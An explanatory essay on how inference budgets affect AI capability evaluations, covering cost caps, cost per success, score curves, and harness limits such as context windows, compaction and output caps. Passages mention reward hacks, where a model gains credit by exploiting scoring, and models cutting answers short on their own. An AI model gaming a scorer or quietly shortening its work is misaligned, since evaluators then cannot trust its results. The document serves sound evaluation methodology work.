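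Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of specific capabilities that assume a large inference budget. He notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute. In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Cerruti wants evaluators to include the attacker's budget in the threat model and to state the conditions under which a safety claim holds.

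A cap based on an attacker's money needs a margin, because the attacker will not use the evaluator's harness. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports one comparison of agent configurations in which cost differed 33-fold on identical tasks. An attacker with a more efficient setup could spend $1,000 to get a result that costs the evaluator several times as much. An unskilled attacker might get less for the same money, because they may not be able to reproduce a good harness.

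Prices fall as well. Irregular imagines a task whose cost falls tenfold in a year, from $500 to $50. Brown suggests that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold drop. Both are illustrations, not forecasts. Brown's drop presumably depends on better models, which would need their own tests. For a claim about one existing model, the relevant change is in the price of running that model.

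Suppose the attacker has $1,000 per task, the claim has to hold for a year, and the evaluator expects prices to fall tenfold in that time. The cap should then be $10,000 at today's prices, before any margin for a better harness.

The evaluator should still report the score at small budgets. As McFadyen and colleagues point out, the low end of the curve shows what people with few resources could do, and there are many more of them than people with large resources.

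An attacker is sometimes limited by the number of attempts they can make rather than by money. Irregular notes that in an operation against a well-defended target, a failed attempt can alert the defenders or close off the route. The success rate within a few attempts then matters more than the cost.

### The budget with the lowest cost per success

Irregular also proposes a measure called the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If $C(B)$ is the average cost of a run under cap $B$ and $p(B)$ is the success rate, then

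$$K(B) = \frac{C(B)}{p(B)}.$$

The average cost per success can make a low score look much more worrying. A model that Irregular tested solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. In a harder network attack, the success rate was 4.16% and each run cost $40.18, so a success cost $965 on average.

In their joint post, AISI and Irregular suggest using cost per success to choose a budget. Under a very small cap, almost every run fails and the cost per success is high. This cost falls as the cap rises and more runs succeed, but eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. Both organisations saw this dip on subsets of their difficult tasks, and they recommend setting the budget at the lowest point to measure capability without overspending.

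But the dip shows where the money works best, and a model can solve many more tasks beyond it. Here is another invented example, with 100 runs spread over a set of tasks:

| Cap on total tokens | Cost of all runs | Successful runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 | 2 | $25.00 |
| 5 million | $200 | 20 | $10.00 |
| 50 million | $1,500 | 40 | $37.50 |

The average cost per success is lowest with a cap of 5 million tokens, but the model succeeds twice as often at 50 million. The 20 additional successes cost $65 each, which raises the average. An attacker who could solve the same tasks by repeating runs capped at 5 million tokens would have no reason to pay that. But the model may never solve some of these tasks within 5 million tokens, however many times it is run.

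*When Agents Slow Down* finds that agents improve quickly at first, but one long session eventually does worse than several independent sessions using the same total number of tokens. Knowing when this happens helps an evaluator decide when to start a new session, but the agent may still be improving at that point.

Cost per success has a further drawback for inability claims. If the model never succeeds, there is no dip to find, and the evaluator can calculate only a lower limit on the cost per success. After $n$ independent failures, with $n$ reasonably large, a success rate of up to about $3/n$ is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. The cost per success could therefore be as low as about a third of the total spent. If a task is still unsolved after $10,000 worth of separate runs, a success might cost an attacker as little as about $3,300.

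The lowest cost per success is therefore a good cap for claiming that a model cannot do a task at the usual cost, provided the model sometimes succeeds. Any stronger claim requires a higher cap.

### What a large cap costs

With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average cost, running one model five times on each of 71 tasks (355 runs) would cost about $3,550.

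Ten dollars is a low price for 50 million tokens, which would cost $750 at Claude Opus 4.1's list price of $15 per million input tokens. The difference is partly because providers charge much less for cached text. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, 99% of the tokens across 693 runs were input, and about 95% of that input came from the cache. Runs that succeed early also cost less because they stop before reaching the cap.

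The simplest estimate is that raising the cap tenfold also raises the cost tenfold, to $35,500. The true figure should be somewhat lower because runs that have already succeeded don't get longer. Suppose 213 of the 355 runs succeed at an average cost of $4 and the other 142 reach the cap at $19 each, for the same total of $3,550. If the evaluator raises the cap to 500 million tokens and none of the 142 runs succeeds, they cost $190 each and the whole test costs about $27,800. The saving is modest because most of the original cost came from the failed runs.

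A better way to save money is to use the large cap only for tasks the model has not solved at all, since an inability claim is about those tasks. If there are 16 of them, 80 runs at $190 each cost $15,200. The evaluator loses some information about how reliably the model solves the other tasks, but none about which tasks remain unsolved.

Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Repeating every run eight times would cost about $320,000. Testing one model on one set of tasks at 500 million tokens costs nearly as much as that entire leaderboard did, and testing ten models would cost more than $250,000.

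Returns also diminish. In AISI's cyber tests, scores rose by a steady amount with each doubling of the budget. At that rate, each further gain of the same size requires twice as much extra budget as the one before.

Outside testers may not have time to run large evaluations before a model's release, whatever their budget. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get days with a new model instead of weeks, and often share a single rate-limited connection.

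### When the plateau is out of reach

Brown raises a more basic problem with testing up to a plateau. He points out that the time models can usefully spend on a problem has grown in a few years from seconds with o1 to days or weeks with today's harnesses. If a model could work for months, the only way to be certain what it can do after a month would be to run it for a month. Its score might then keep rising past any budget an evaluator could test.

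In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes reporting the whole score-versus-budget curve and projecting it to larger budgets. He also calls on developers to update their safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

METR describes a more practical approach, the "score at practical plateau". The evaluator picks a slope in advance, raises the budget until the curve is flatter than that, and reports the score there. METR considers this roughly equivalent to reporting the score at the highest reasonable spending. The method gives the evaluator a clear stopping point, as long as the curve flattens.

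How much this leaves out depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose an evaluator stops at $100 per task because the score is rising by only one percentage point for each tenfold increase in budget. Brown's $10 million is five more tenfold increases away. If the slope stays the same, they add five points, which is three or four tasks in a set of 71. A customer comparing products can ignore those tasks, but a government worried about one particular attack cannot, because that attack may be one of them.

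There is some evidence that plateaus come sooner than Brown fears. Ord writes that current techniques often reach a level that no amount of extra compute can exceed, typically after compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. But the research he cites for that range dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and he expects developers to keep finding ways to move the plateau to higher levels of compute.

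In an example from Brown's lecture, taking the most common of many answers (majority voting) raised the language model Minerva's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped rising before 100 answers. Reasoning models later offered a different way to use more compute. The plateau was a limit of majority voting, not of what language models could do with a larger budget.

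Brown's objection therefore rules out the claim that a model cannot do a task at any budget. It also makes direct tests of what a state could achieve impractical, since a single $10 million run on each of 71 tasks would cost $710 million. But an evaluator can still test up to $1,000 or $10,000 per task and make a claim about attackers with that much to spend.

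## Running the sweep and drawing the curve

After choosing a cap, an evaluator has to measure the score at a range of budgets up to it. In such a sweep, the same model attempts the same tasks in the same harness, and only the budget changes.

### Setting up the sweep

The evaluator first chooses a unit for the inference budget. Total tokens suit most agent tests because they cover everything the model reads and writes. But some tasks have large costs outside the model. When METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A token count would have missed that spending, so dollars are a better unit there.

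In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted tool calls instead. They studied agents that search the web, where the number of searches limits how much outside information an agent can find. They also considered it impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance for a task with many steps. Logging tokens, turns, tool calls, time and money for every run lets the evaluator redraw the curve in another unit without paying for new runs.

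The budgets should rise by roughly equal ratios, for example 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million tokens, because scores tend to rise each time the budget is multiplied. AISI illustrates the effect of a larger budget with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If every doubling adds the same amount, each adds about 5.4 points, and going from 2 to 4 million tokens helps as much as going from 25 to 50 million. Evenly spaced budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 million would miss any change below 20 million.

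Everything except the inference budget has to stay fixed, including the model version, prompts, tools and reasoning settings. Technical faults, such as a slow connection, should not count as failures, so McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes.

Comparing two models also requires testing both at some of the same budgets. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discusses a chart of OpenAI's o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. The lower-compute version of o3 used more than ten times as much compute as the lowest-compute version of o1, and the higher-compute version used more than a thousand times as much. Because the two models had no budget in common, readers could not tell from the chart how much of o3's higher score came from the extra compute.

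Each task needs several independent runs because success depends partly on luck. METR launches six per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then checks whether the model had enough tokens and looks for reward hacks, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. If a model finds a loophole after 40 million tokens, the curve shows an extra success that seems to come from the larger budget.

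For each successful run, the evaluator records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. For each failed run, they record how many tokens the model had used when the run ended, and what ended it.

### From runs to a curve

McFadyen and colleagues turn these records into a curve with a simple formula. Let $s_i$ be the score credited to run $i$, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The curve for one run is

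$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } t \ge \kappa_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the curve for the whole test is the average over all $N$ runs:

$$S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t).$$

On a task that a model either passes or fails, $s_i$ is 1 if any answer in the run was correct and 0 if none was. Each run's curve therefore stays at 0 until the first correct answer, then jumps to 1.

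Suppose a model makes ten runs, each capped at 100 million tokens. Six succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 2, 6, 18 and 45 million tokens, and the other four fail.

| Budget (total tokens) | Runs solved | Score | Gain over previous budget (points) | Gain per extra million tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 0 | 0% | | |
| 1 million | 2 | 20% | 20 | 28.6 |
| 3 million | 3 | 30% | 10 | 5.0 |
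| 10 million | 4 | 40% | 10 | 1.4 |
| 30 million | 5 | 50% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 6 | 60% | 10 | 0.14 |

From 1 million tokens on, the model succeeds in one more run each time the budget roughly triples. With the budget on a logarithmic axis, these points lie on a nearly straight line that is still rising at the cap.

The same ten runs look very different at evenly spaced budgets:

| Budget (total tokens) | Score |
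|---|---|
| 20 million | 50% |
| 40 million | 50% |
| 60 million | 60% |
| 80 million | 60% |
| 100 million | 60% |

On a linear axis, the curve rises steeply at the left edge, rises once more at 45 million tokens and stays flat for the remaining 55 million. This flat stretch is consistent with steady growth on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't establish a plateau. The later successes each took roughly three times as many tokens as the one before, so the next would be due at about 135 million tokens, beyond the 100-million-token cap. Ten runs are far too few to show that the growth would continue, but nothing in the curve suggests that it has stopped.

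Forethought warns against the opposite mistake of reading a straight line on a logarithmic axis as healthy progress, when each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute again. In the example, going from 30 to 100 million tokens solves only one more run in ten. A company deciding whether to pay for that should look at the linear axis. The logarithmic axis is better for judging an inability claim, because an attacker may have ten or a hundred times the evaluator's budget.

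The line cannot stay straight forever, since no score can exceed 100%. Forethought notes that over a wide enough range the curve is usually S-shaped, with the straight part between scores of about 20% and 80%. The curve can therefore be flat at the bottom as well as at the top. In the example, someone who stopped at 0.3 million tokens would have seen only a flat line at zero.

### What a curve that never falls can hide

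Once the model gives a correct answer, the formula counts the run as correct from then on, so the curve cannot fall. The curve therefore doesn't show whether the model kept the right answer or later replaced it with a wrong one.

For the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first answer or only the last. Scores fell most on HealthBench and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer kept it. The findings about longer runs and repeated attempts held under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best answer from each run recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

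The right scoring rule depends on the claim. An attacker who can test each answer needs only one correct answer somewhere in the run, so the rising curve is the relevant one. A patient who asks for medical advice usually can't tell which of several answers is best, so the curve for the last answer is more relevant. An evaluator can report that curve alongside the usual one with almost no extra work, since both come from the same runs.

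The formula also makes partial scores too low at small budgets, so the growth looks too steep. On HealthBench, $s_i$ is the highest score in the run, and the formula counts the run as zero until the model reaches that score. If a model scores 0.50 early on and 0.52 much later, it gets no credit for the 0.50. Plotting the best score so far at each budget avoids the problem. The error cannot explain why HealthBench looked flat, since it would have made the curve rise.

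The best score so far also rises when the measurements are noisy. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, the curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed steady progress, but when METR remeasured the final versions these agents produced, it found no improvement on the starting point. The agents had tried many changes, and some of them got lucky timings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make real improvements, although their original curves overstated them.

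HealthBench carries a similar risk because a language model grades the answers. McFadyen and colleagues compared its grades with those of two stronger models and found errors with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where 1 is full marks. If those errors were independent, the highest grade among three equally good answers would be about 0.2 above their average. The real effect is probably smaller, since errors tended to cluster on the same questions. Still, an evaluator should grade the highest-graded answer a second time before plotting it.

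### One long run or separate runs at each cap

The method described so far takes every point on the curve from the same long runs. A run that first succeeds at 6 million tokens counts as a failure at 3 million and a success at 10 million, so the evaluator doesn't have to repeat it at each cap. Alternatively, the evaluator can do new runs at each cap.

Separate runs add only moderately to the total token use, because small caps use few tokens. If a model never solves a task, one run at each of the six budgets uses 144 million tokens, compared with 100 million for a single long run. The relative difference grows when some runs succeed, since the model has to solve the easy tasks again at every cap. In the ten-run example, the long runs use 472 million tokens. Separate runs at all six caps would use about 756 million, or 60% more, if the model succeeded at the same points.

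If the model doesn't know its budget and the harness behaves the same at every cap, doing separate runs at each cap adds very little. A run capped at 3 million tokens is then no different from the first 3 million tokens of a longer run, apart from chance. METR's July note gives the general condition that each run must depend only on its past and not on expectations about the future. Either the model or the harness can break this condition. For example, METR's reminder to submit when tokens run low would come earlier in a run with a smaller cap.

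People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how the evaluator will score them, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

Liu and colleagues built a Budget Tracker that adds a note after each tool response with the number of calls the agent has used and the number remaining. They tested it on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% of the questions correctly at 10 calls per tool, 10.5% at 30 and 12.6% at 100. With the tracker, it scored 12.8% at 10 calls and 14.6% at 100.

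The tracker also raised scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three search benchmarks. These gains are small, and several are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Some of the improvement may be due to the advice that came with the tracker on how to search when the budget was high or low. The models, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, so newer ones may react differently.

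Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 million tokens starts with slow preparation that an agent with 1 million would skip. After its first million tokens, it would score lower than an agent that had planned for 1 million from the start. A curve taken from long runs would be too low at small budgets and therefore too steep. This error is fairly harmless for an inability claim, because the score at the cap is still right and the steeper curve makes a plateau look less likely.

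A reasonable compromise is to tell the model its budget, draw the curve from long runs, and add separate runs at one or two smaller caps. If the scores from the separate runs match the curve, the evaluator can rely on the long runs for the points in between. If those scores are clearly higher, the low end of the curve needs separate runs, especially when the claim concerns people who can't spend much.

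### Reasoning, turns and total tokens

A cap on total tokens is usually one of several limits, and raising one doesn't raise the others. Many models also have a limit on reasoning tokens per call, which controls how long the model can think before its next action or answer. A turn limit controls how many actions it can take.

McFadyen and colleagues varied the total budget but fixed reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call. They chose this limit because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. The best setting could differ for FrontierMath or programming, and they didn't test that. A problem that needs one very long chain of reasoning might stay unsolved at 16,000 tokens per call, even if the model can make hundreds of calls.

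Irregular's sweep of turns and AISI's sweep of total tokens both used logarithmic axes, but their slopes aren't directly comparable. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs on SWE-Bench Pro, going from 50 turns to 250, a fivefold increase, used about 34 times as many tokens. A curve that rises gently with each tenfold increase in tokens will look much steeper when plotted against turns on a logarithmic axis.

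Testing every combination of six levels for each of the three limits would take 216 combinations. The evaluator can use fewer by setting the reasoning and turn limits generously and sweeping only total tokens. They can then repeat the tasks that no run solved, using the largest token total and, say, four times as much reasoning per call. If the model now solves some of them, the earlier reasoning limit was preventing success, which the token curve alone could not have shown.

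Published reports are often little help in choosing these settings. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 69% gave no token limit and 93% gave no turn limit.

### Resubmission and feedback

The evaluator also has to decide how many answers a model may submit in a run and what feedback, if any, it gets after each one. McFadyen and colleagues measured the rise from a model's first score to the best score it reached by resubmitting. The table gives the average rise for six models, with and without oracle feedback.

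| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 and 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 and 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 and 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 and 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 and 3 |

Resubmission helped on every benchmark, even when the model got no feedback on its earlier answers. The gains were largely unrelated to how much a larger token budget helped. HealthBench scores rose by more than 12 points with resubmission but hardly at all beyond 16,000 tokens, presumably because a few short answers fit within that budget. Some of the HealthBench gain may come from noisy grading, since the analysis counts the highest-scoring answer in each run.

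Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the published gains imply that the models scored about 24% with their first answer, 33% after resubmitting without feedback and 50% with feedback. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake them for results from three different generations of models.

The three scores measure different abilities. The first-answer score is how often the model is right on its first attempt. The score after resubmission without feedback is how often a correct answer appears anywhere in the run, although the user would still have to recognise it. The score with feedback is how often the model can find the answer when it reliably learns that its earlier attempts were wrong.

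That last condition is realistic for many dangerous tasks. Someone trying to break into a server finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, and AISI's cyber tests tell the model whether it has completed the task. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback realistic where code, formal proofs or tools can check an answer, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

Feedback is usually the safer choice for an inability claim, because a model that fails even with this help has failed a more generous test. It also saves tokens, since the harness can end a run at the first correct answer. Without feedback, the run has to continue until the budget runs out or the model keeps repeating itself. But feedback rewards guessing, and removing multiple-choice questions doesn't fully prevent this. If the answer is a whole number below 20, a model with enough submissions can still find it by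 elimination. The evaluator should limit submissions on such questions or leave them out.

The prompt after each answer also matters. Liu and colleagues told search agents "you still have remaining tool budget" and asked them to explore other sources. This raised standard agents' scores, but the scores then levelled off, while agents that also had the Budget Tracker kept improving.

Changing the protocol can remove an apparent plateau. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4's score levelled off before the cap of 5 million tokens without feedback, but was still rising at the cap with feedback.

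## Finding limits that make the curve look flat

A score-versus-budget curve levels off when no more runs succeed, sometimes because every run has already ended. If every unsolved run has stopped by 8 million tokens, the score at 100 million must equal the score at 10 million. Medical researchers often print the number of patients still under observation below a survival curve, so readers can see where there is little data. An evaluator can likewise print the number of unsolved runs still going at each budget. Where that number is close to zero, a flat stretch is almost no evidence about what a larger budget would do.

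### A full context window

Without compaction, a run usually ends when its record fills the context window. Suppose each turn adds $r$ tokens and the window holds $W$. The window is full after $n = W/r$ turns, and the total by then, including all the rereading, is

$$T = r(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{r\,n(n+1)}{2} \approx \frac{W^2}{2r}.$$

For the earlier example of 2,000 tokens per turn and a 200,000-token window, this gives about 10 million total tokens, so raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million has no effect.

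| Tokens added per turn | Turns to fill a 200,000-token window | Total tokens used by then | Turns to fill a 1-million-token window | Total tokens used by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 40 million | 2,000 | 1 billion |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10 million | 500 | 250 million |
| 10,000 | 20 | 2 million | 100 | 50 million |

The total number of tokens a run can use grows with the square of the context window, so a window five times as large allows about 25 times as many tokens. In a harness without compaction, a newer model's curve may rise for longer than an older model's only because its window is larger. Long tool outputs lower the total, so a model that prints whole files at 10,000 tokens per turn fills its window after using only 2 million total tokens.

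The usual sign of a full context window is an error message about input length, together with many runs ending at similar token totals. Some harnesses delete the oldest messages instead of ending the run, which is harder to notice. The run continues to the token cap, but the model may no longer have the instructions or its early findings. Logging the input length at each call makes this visible, because the length climbs to the size of the window and stays there.

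Compaction removes the context window's limit on the number of turns by replacing earlier turns with a summary. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the harness did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. If each turn added 2,000 tokens and each summary took 10,000, the first compaction would come after 65 turns and later ones every 60 turns. Each cycle would use a little over 4 million total tokens, so a budget of 100 million would allow roughly 1,400 turns, compared with the 100 that fit in the smallest window without compaction.

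AISI also relied on compaction to reach 50 million tokens in its cyber tests. If those runs resembled the example here, a harness without compaction would have missed most of the solutions found after 10 million tokens, and the curve would have looked flat.

### Compaction that loses information

A 10,000-token summary is one-thirteenth the length of a 130,000-token record. If it leaves out a password the model found, or the fact that an approach failed, the model has to discover it again. At worst, a long run turns into a series of short ones that repeat each other. The run still uses its full budget, so neither the token count nor the recorded reason for ending shows that anything went wrong.

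An evaluator can check whether compaction is losing information by counting how many commands after each compaction repeat commands from before it. Some repetition is normal, since programmers also run the same tests many times, but a model that explores the same folders after every summary has probably lost what it learned. The evaluator can also check when successes happen. If the model solves no task in the whole suite after the second or third compaction, the summaries are a likely cause of the flat curve. AISI's late solutions show that its compaction kept enough information for those tasks, though other tasks may depend on details that a summary tends to drop.

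To test whether compaction is the problem, the evaluator can repeat the unsolved tasks with longer summaries, or give the model a notes file that the harness never deletes. A second compaction method is worth trying because a poor one can hurt performance. For example, METR's harness with automatic compaction seemed to perform worse than its usual harness.

### Output caps that cut off answers

Harnesses also limit how much a model can write in a single reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured how this limit affects the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, changing only the maximum reply length.

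| Maximum answer length (tokens) | Correct | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The score rose by less than five percentage points when the limit increased sixteenfold, from 8 to 128 tokens, and then by 87 points when the limit increased another fourfold. Someone who stopped at 128 tokens could have drawn a nearly flat curve and concluded that the model cannot do school mathematics. That would be wrong because almost every answer hit the limit, as the last column shows.

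Verma also compared individual answers at different limits. On 512 of the problems, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on all 1,319 problems left 99.47% of the final answers unchanged. Of the seven answers that changed, none became correct and one became wrong. The average length rose only from 290 to 293 tokens, so the model used almost none of the extra tokens.

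That is good evidence of a plateau in answer length for one small model with one prompt, but it doesn't apply to other settings of the same model. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode and allowed 256 tokens in total, the reasoning used all 256, leaving none for an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. Evaluators should therefore log reasoning and answer tokens separately for reasoning models.

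In agent tests, a limit on the length of each reply can cut off a command partway through. The harness returns an error, the model writes the same long command again, and the limit cuts it off again. Such a run uses many tokens without making progress on the task. The provider normally records why each reply ended, so the evaluator can count the replies that stopped at the limit and raise the limit until almost none do.

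A faulty scorer can also lower the curve. Verma scored one fixed set of outputs using three different rules for finding the final answer in the text, and got 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. A rule that misses correct answers lowers the score at every budget, so the curve flattens at a lower level, and more tokens won't correct this. Checking a sample of failed answers by hand takes little time and needs no new runs.

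### A disputed collapse on puzzles

The best-known argument about output limits began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

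Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, even though most were far below the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limitation because the models failed to use the available budget.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had treated an unwillingness to write out the answer as an inability to solve the puzzle. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. But the solution for eight disks takes about 2,600, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at that size. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models shorten long answers on their own. In one output from another user's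 replication, the model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Most of the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The method is widely known, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Writing the program shows that a model can produce the algorithm, which is a different skill from carrying out thousands of moves without error.

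Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation more directly by removing the need for a long answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still began to fail at around eight. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onwards. In most of those trials they made no illegal moves but used many tokens going back and forth without finishing.

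A small chance of error on each move could explain much of the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each move would complete the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 8% of the time and the 1,023 moves for ten disks 0.003% of the time. A constant error rate would look like a sudden collapse, and a larger token limit would not help unless the model used the extra tokens to check its moves.

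This also fits the Apple team's finding that giving the models the algorithm did not help. It cannot be the complete explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. A constant error rate would not produce that difference.

The dispute over a second puzzle, River Crossing, was simpler. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that with six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the test had counted these cases as failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved even the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but it had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

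A model that can write up to 200 correct moves in River Crossing is unlikely to fail at the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi merely because the answer is long. Output limits explain the failures on the largest towers, and shortened answers may explain some of the others, but the failures at eight disks look mostly real. They support the claim that these 2025 models could not reliably carry out long solutions move by move without tools, but not the claim that the models could not solve the puzzle, since a harness that let them run code would probably have changed the result.

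### Turn limits, timeouts and failing machines

A turn limit is easy to spot because many runs end after exactly the same number of turns. Two limits acting together are harder to notice. According to the survey of published evaluations by McFadyen and colleagues, the original SWE-Bench Pro evaluation allowed 50 turns and $2 per run. If a typical run reaches both limits at about the same point, raising only one changes the score little, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

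Time limits are common, but 77% of the sources in the same survey did not say how long a run could last. A time limit also limits tokens, by an amount that depends on the speed of the service. At 50 output tokens per second, a 15-minute limit allows at most 45,000 output tokens, and fewer if the model has to wait for its commands to finish. The same model would therefore score lower when the service is slow. When a time limit is cutting runs off, they end after the same elapsed time but at very different token counts.

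Individual commands have time limits too. McFadyen and colleagues stopped any tool call after 180 seconds and returned an error to the model. On FrontierMath, a model's submitted function had 30 seconds to compute its answer. A correct function that needs 40 seconds would fail at every token budget. The evaluator can check for this by rerunning the submitted code with a longer limit, which requires no new model calls.

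Crashes and lost connections mainly affect the high-budget end of the curve, since longer runs have more time to be interrupted. If the test machine has a 2% chance of crashing in any hour, 98% of one-hour runs finish without a crash, but only 62% of 24-hour runs do. Counting the crashes as failures would flatten the curve at the budgets that matter most for an inability claim. AISI expects larger budgets to require test environments that stay stable through long sessions.

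When unrelated tasks fail at the same moment, or error messages appear that the model's actions don't explain, the cause is usually a machine fault. The harness should save its state regularly so that a run can resume after a crash. Scorers can also fail. McFadyen and colleagues left out three of the 89 TerminalBench tasks because the scorer did not reliably report a result.

### Models that stop early or misjudge their budget

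A model can also leave most of its budget unspent by submitting early. This shows up as average token use that hardly changes when the cap rises. Submitting early is harmless if the answers are right, as most were in Verma's test at 4,096 tokens. If most are wrong, raising the cap has done little to test whether a larger budget helps. The research agents that stopped after two to four of their ten hours are an example.

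If the model submits early, the harness can save the answer and ask the model to continue. It can also start a new session with the files and notes from the old one, so the model doesn't have to work from a long record of failed attempts. But a model told to keep working may repeat the same checks until the budget is gone, so the evaluator should look at whether the model tries any new approach in the later turns.

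Some models stop early or plan badly because they lack information about their remaining budget. An agent may answer with 95% of its tokens unused, or begin a long computation just before the limit. A running count of the remaining budget, like the Budget Tracker of Liu and colleagues, is a simple remedy, but the count has to be correct. If an evaluator raises the cap but leaves the old limit in the instructions, the model may still plan for the old one.

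### Runs that end in repeated answers

McFadyen and colleagues recorded why each run ended, both with and without feedback on the answers.

| Benchmark | No feedback: repeated answer | No feedback: budget used up | Feedback: correct | Feedback: repeated answer | Feedback: budget used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 1.9% | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
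| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench | 65.5% | 34.5% | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

On four of the five benchmarks, at least 92% of the runs without feedback ended in repeated answers. TerminalBench was the only one where a large share of these runs, 34.5%, used up the budget. It was also the only one where all six models were still improving at the cap.

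HealthBench shows how misleading a large cap can be. The cap was 625 times the usual budget, but no run without feedback reached it, and only 0.5% of those with feedback did. The flat curve is therefore weaker evidence than the size of the cap suggests. It shows that the models stopped improving under this protocol, but not what they would have done with 10 million tokens of actual work. (The 0% for correct answers with feedback arises because HealthBench runs had to earn full marks to count as correct, which never happened.)

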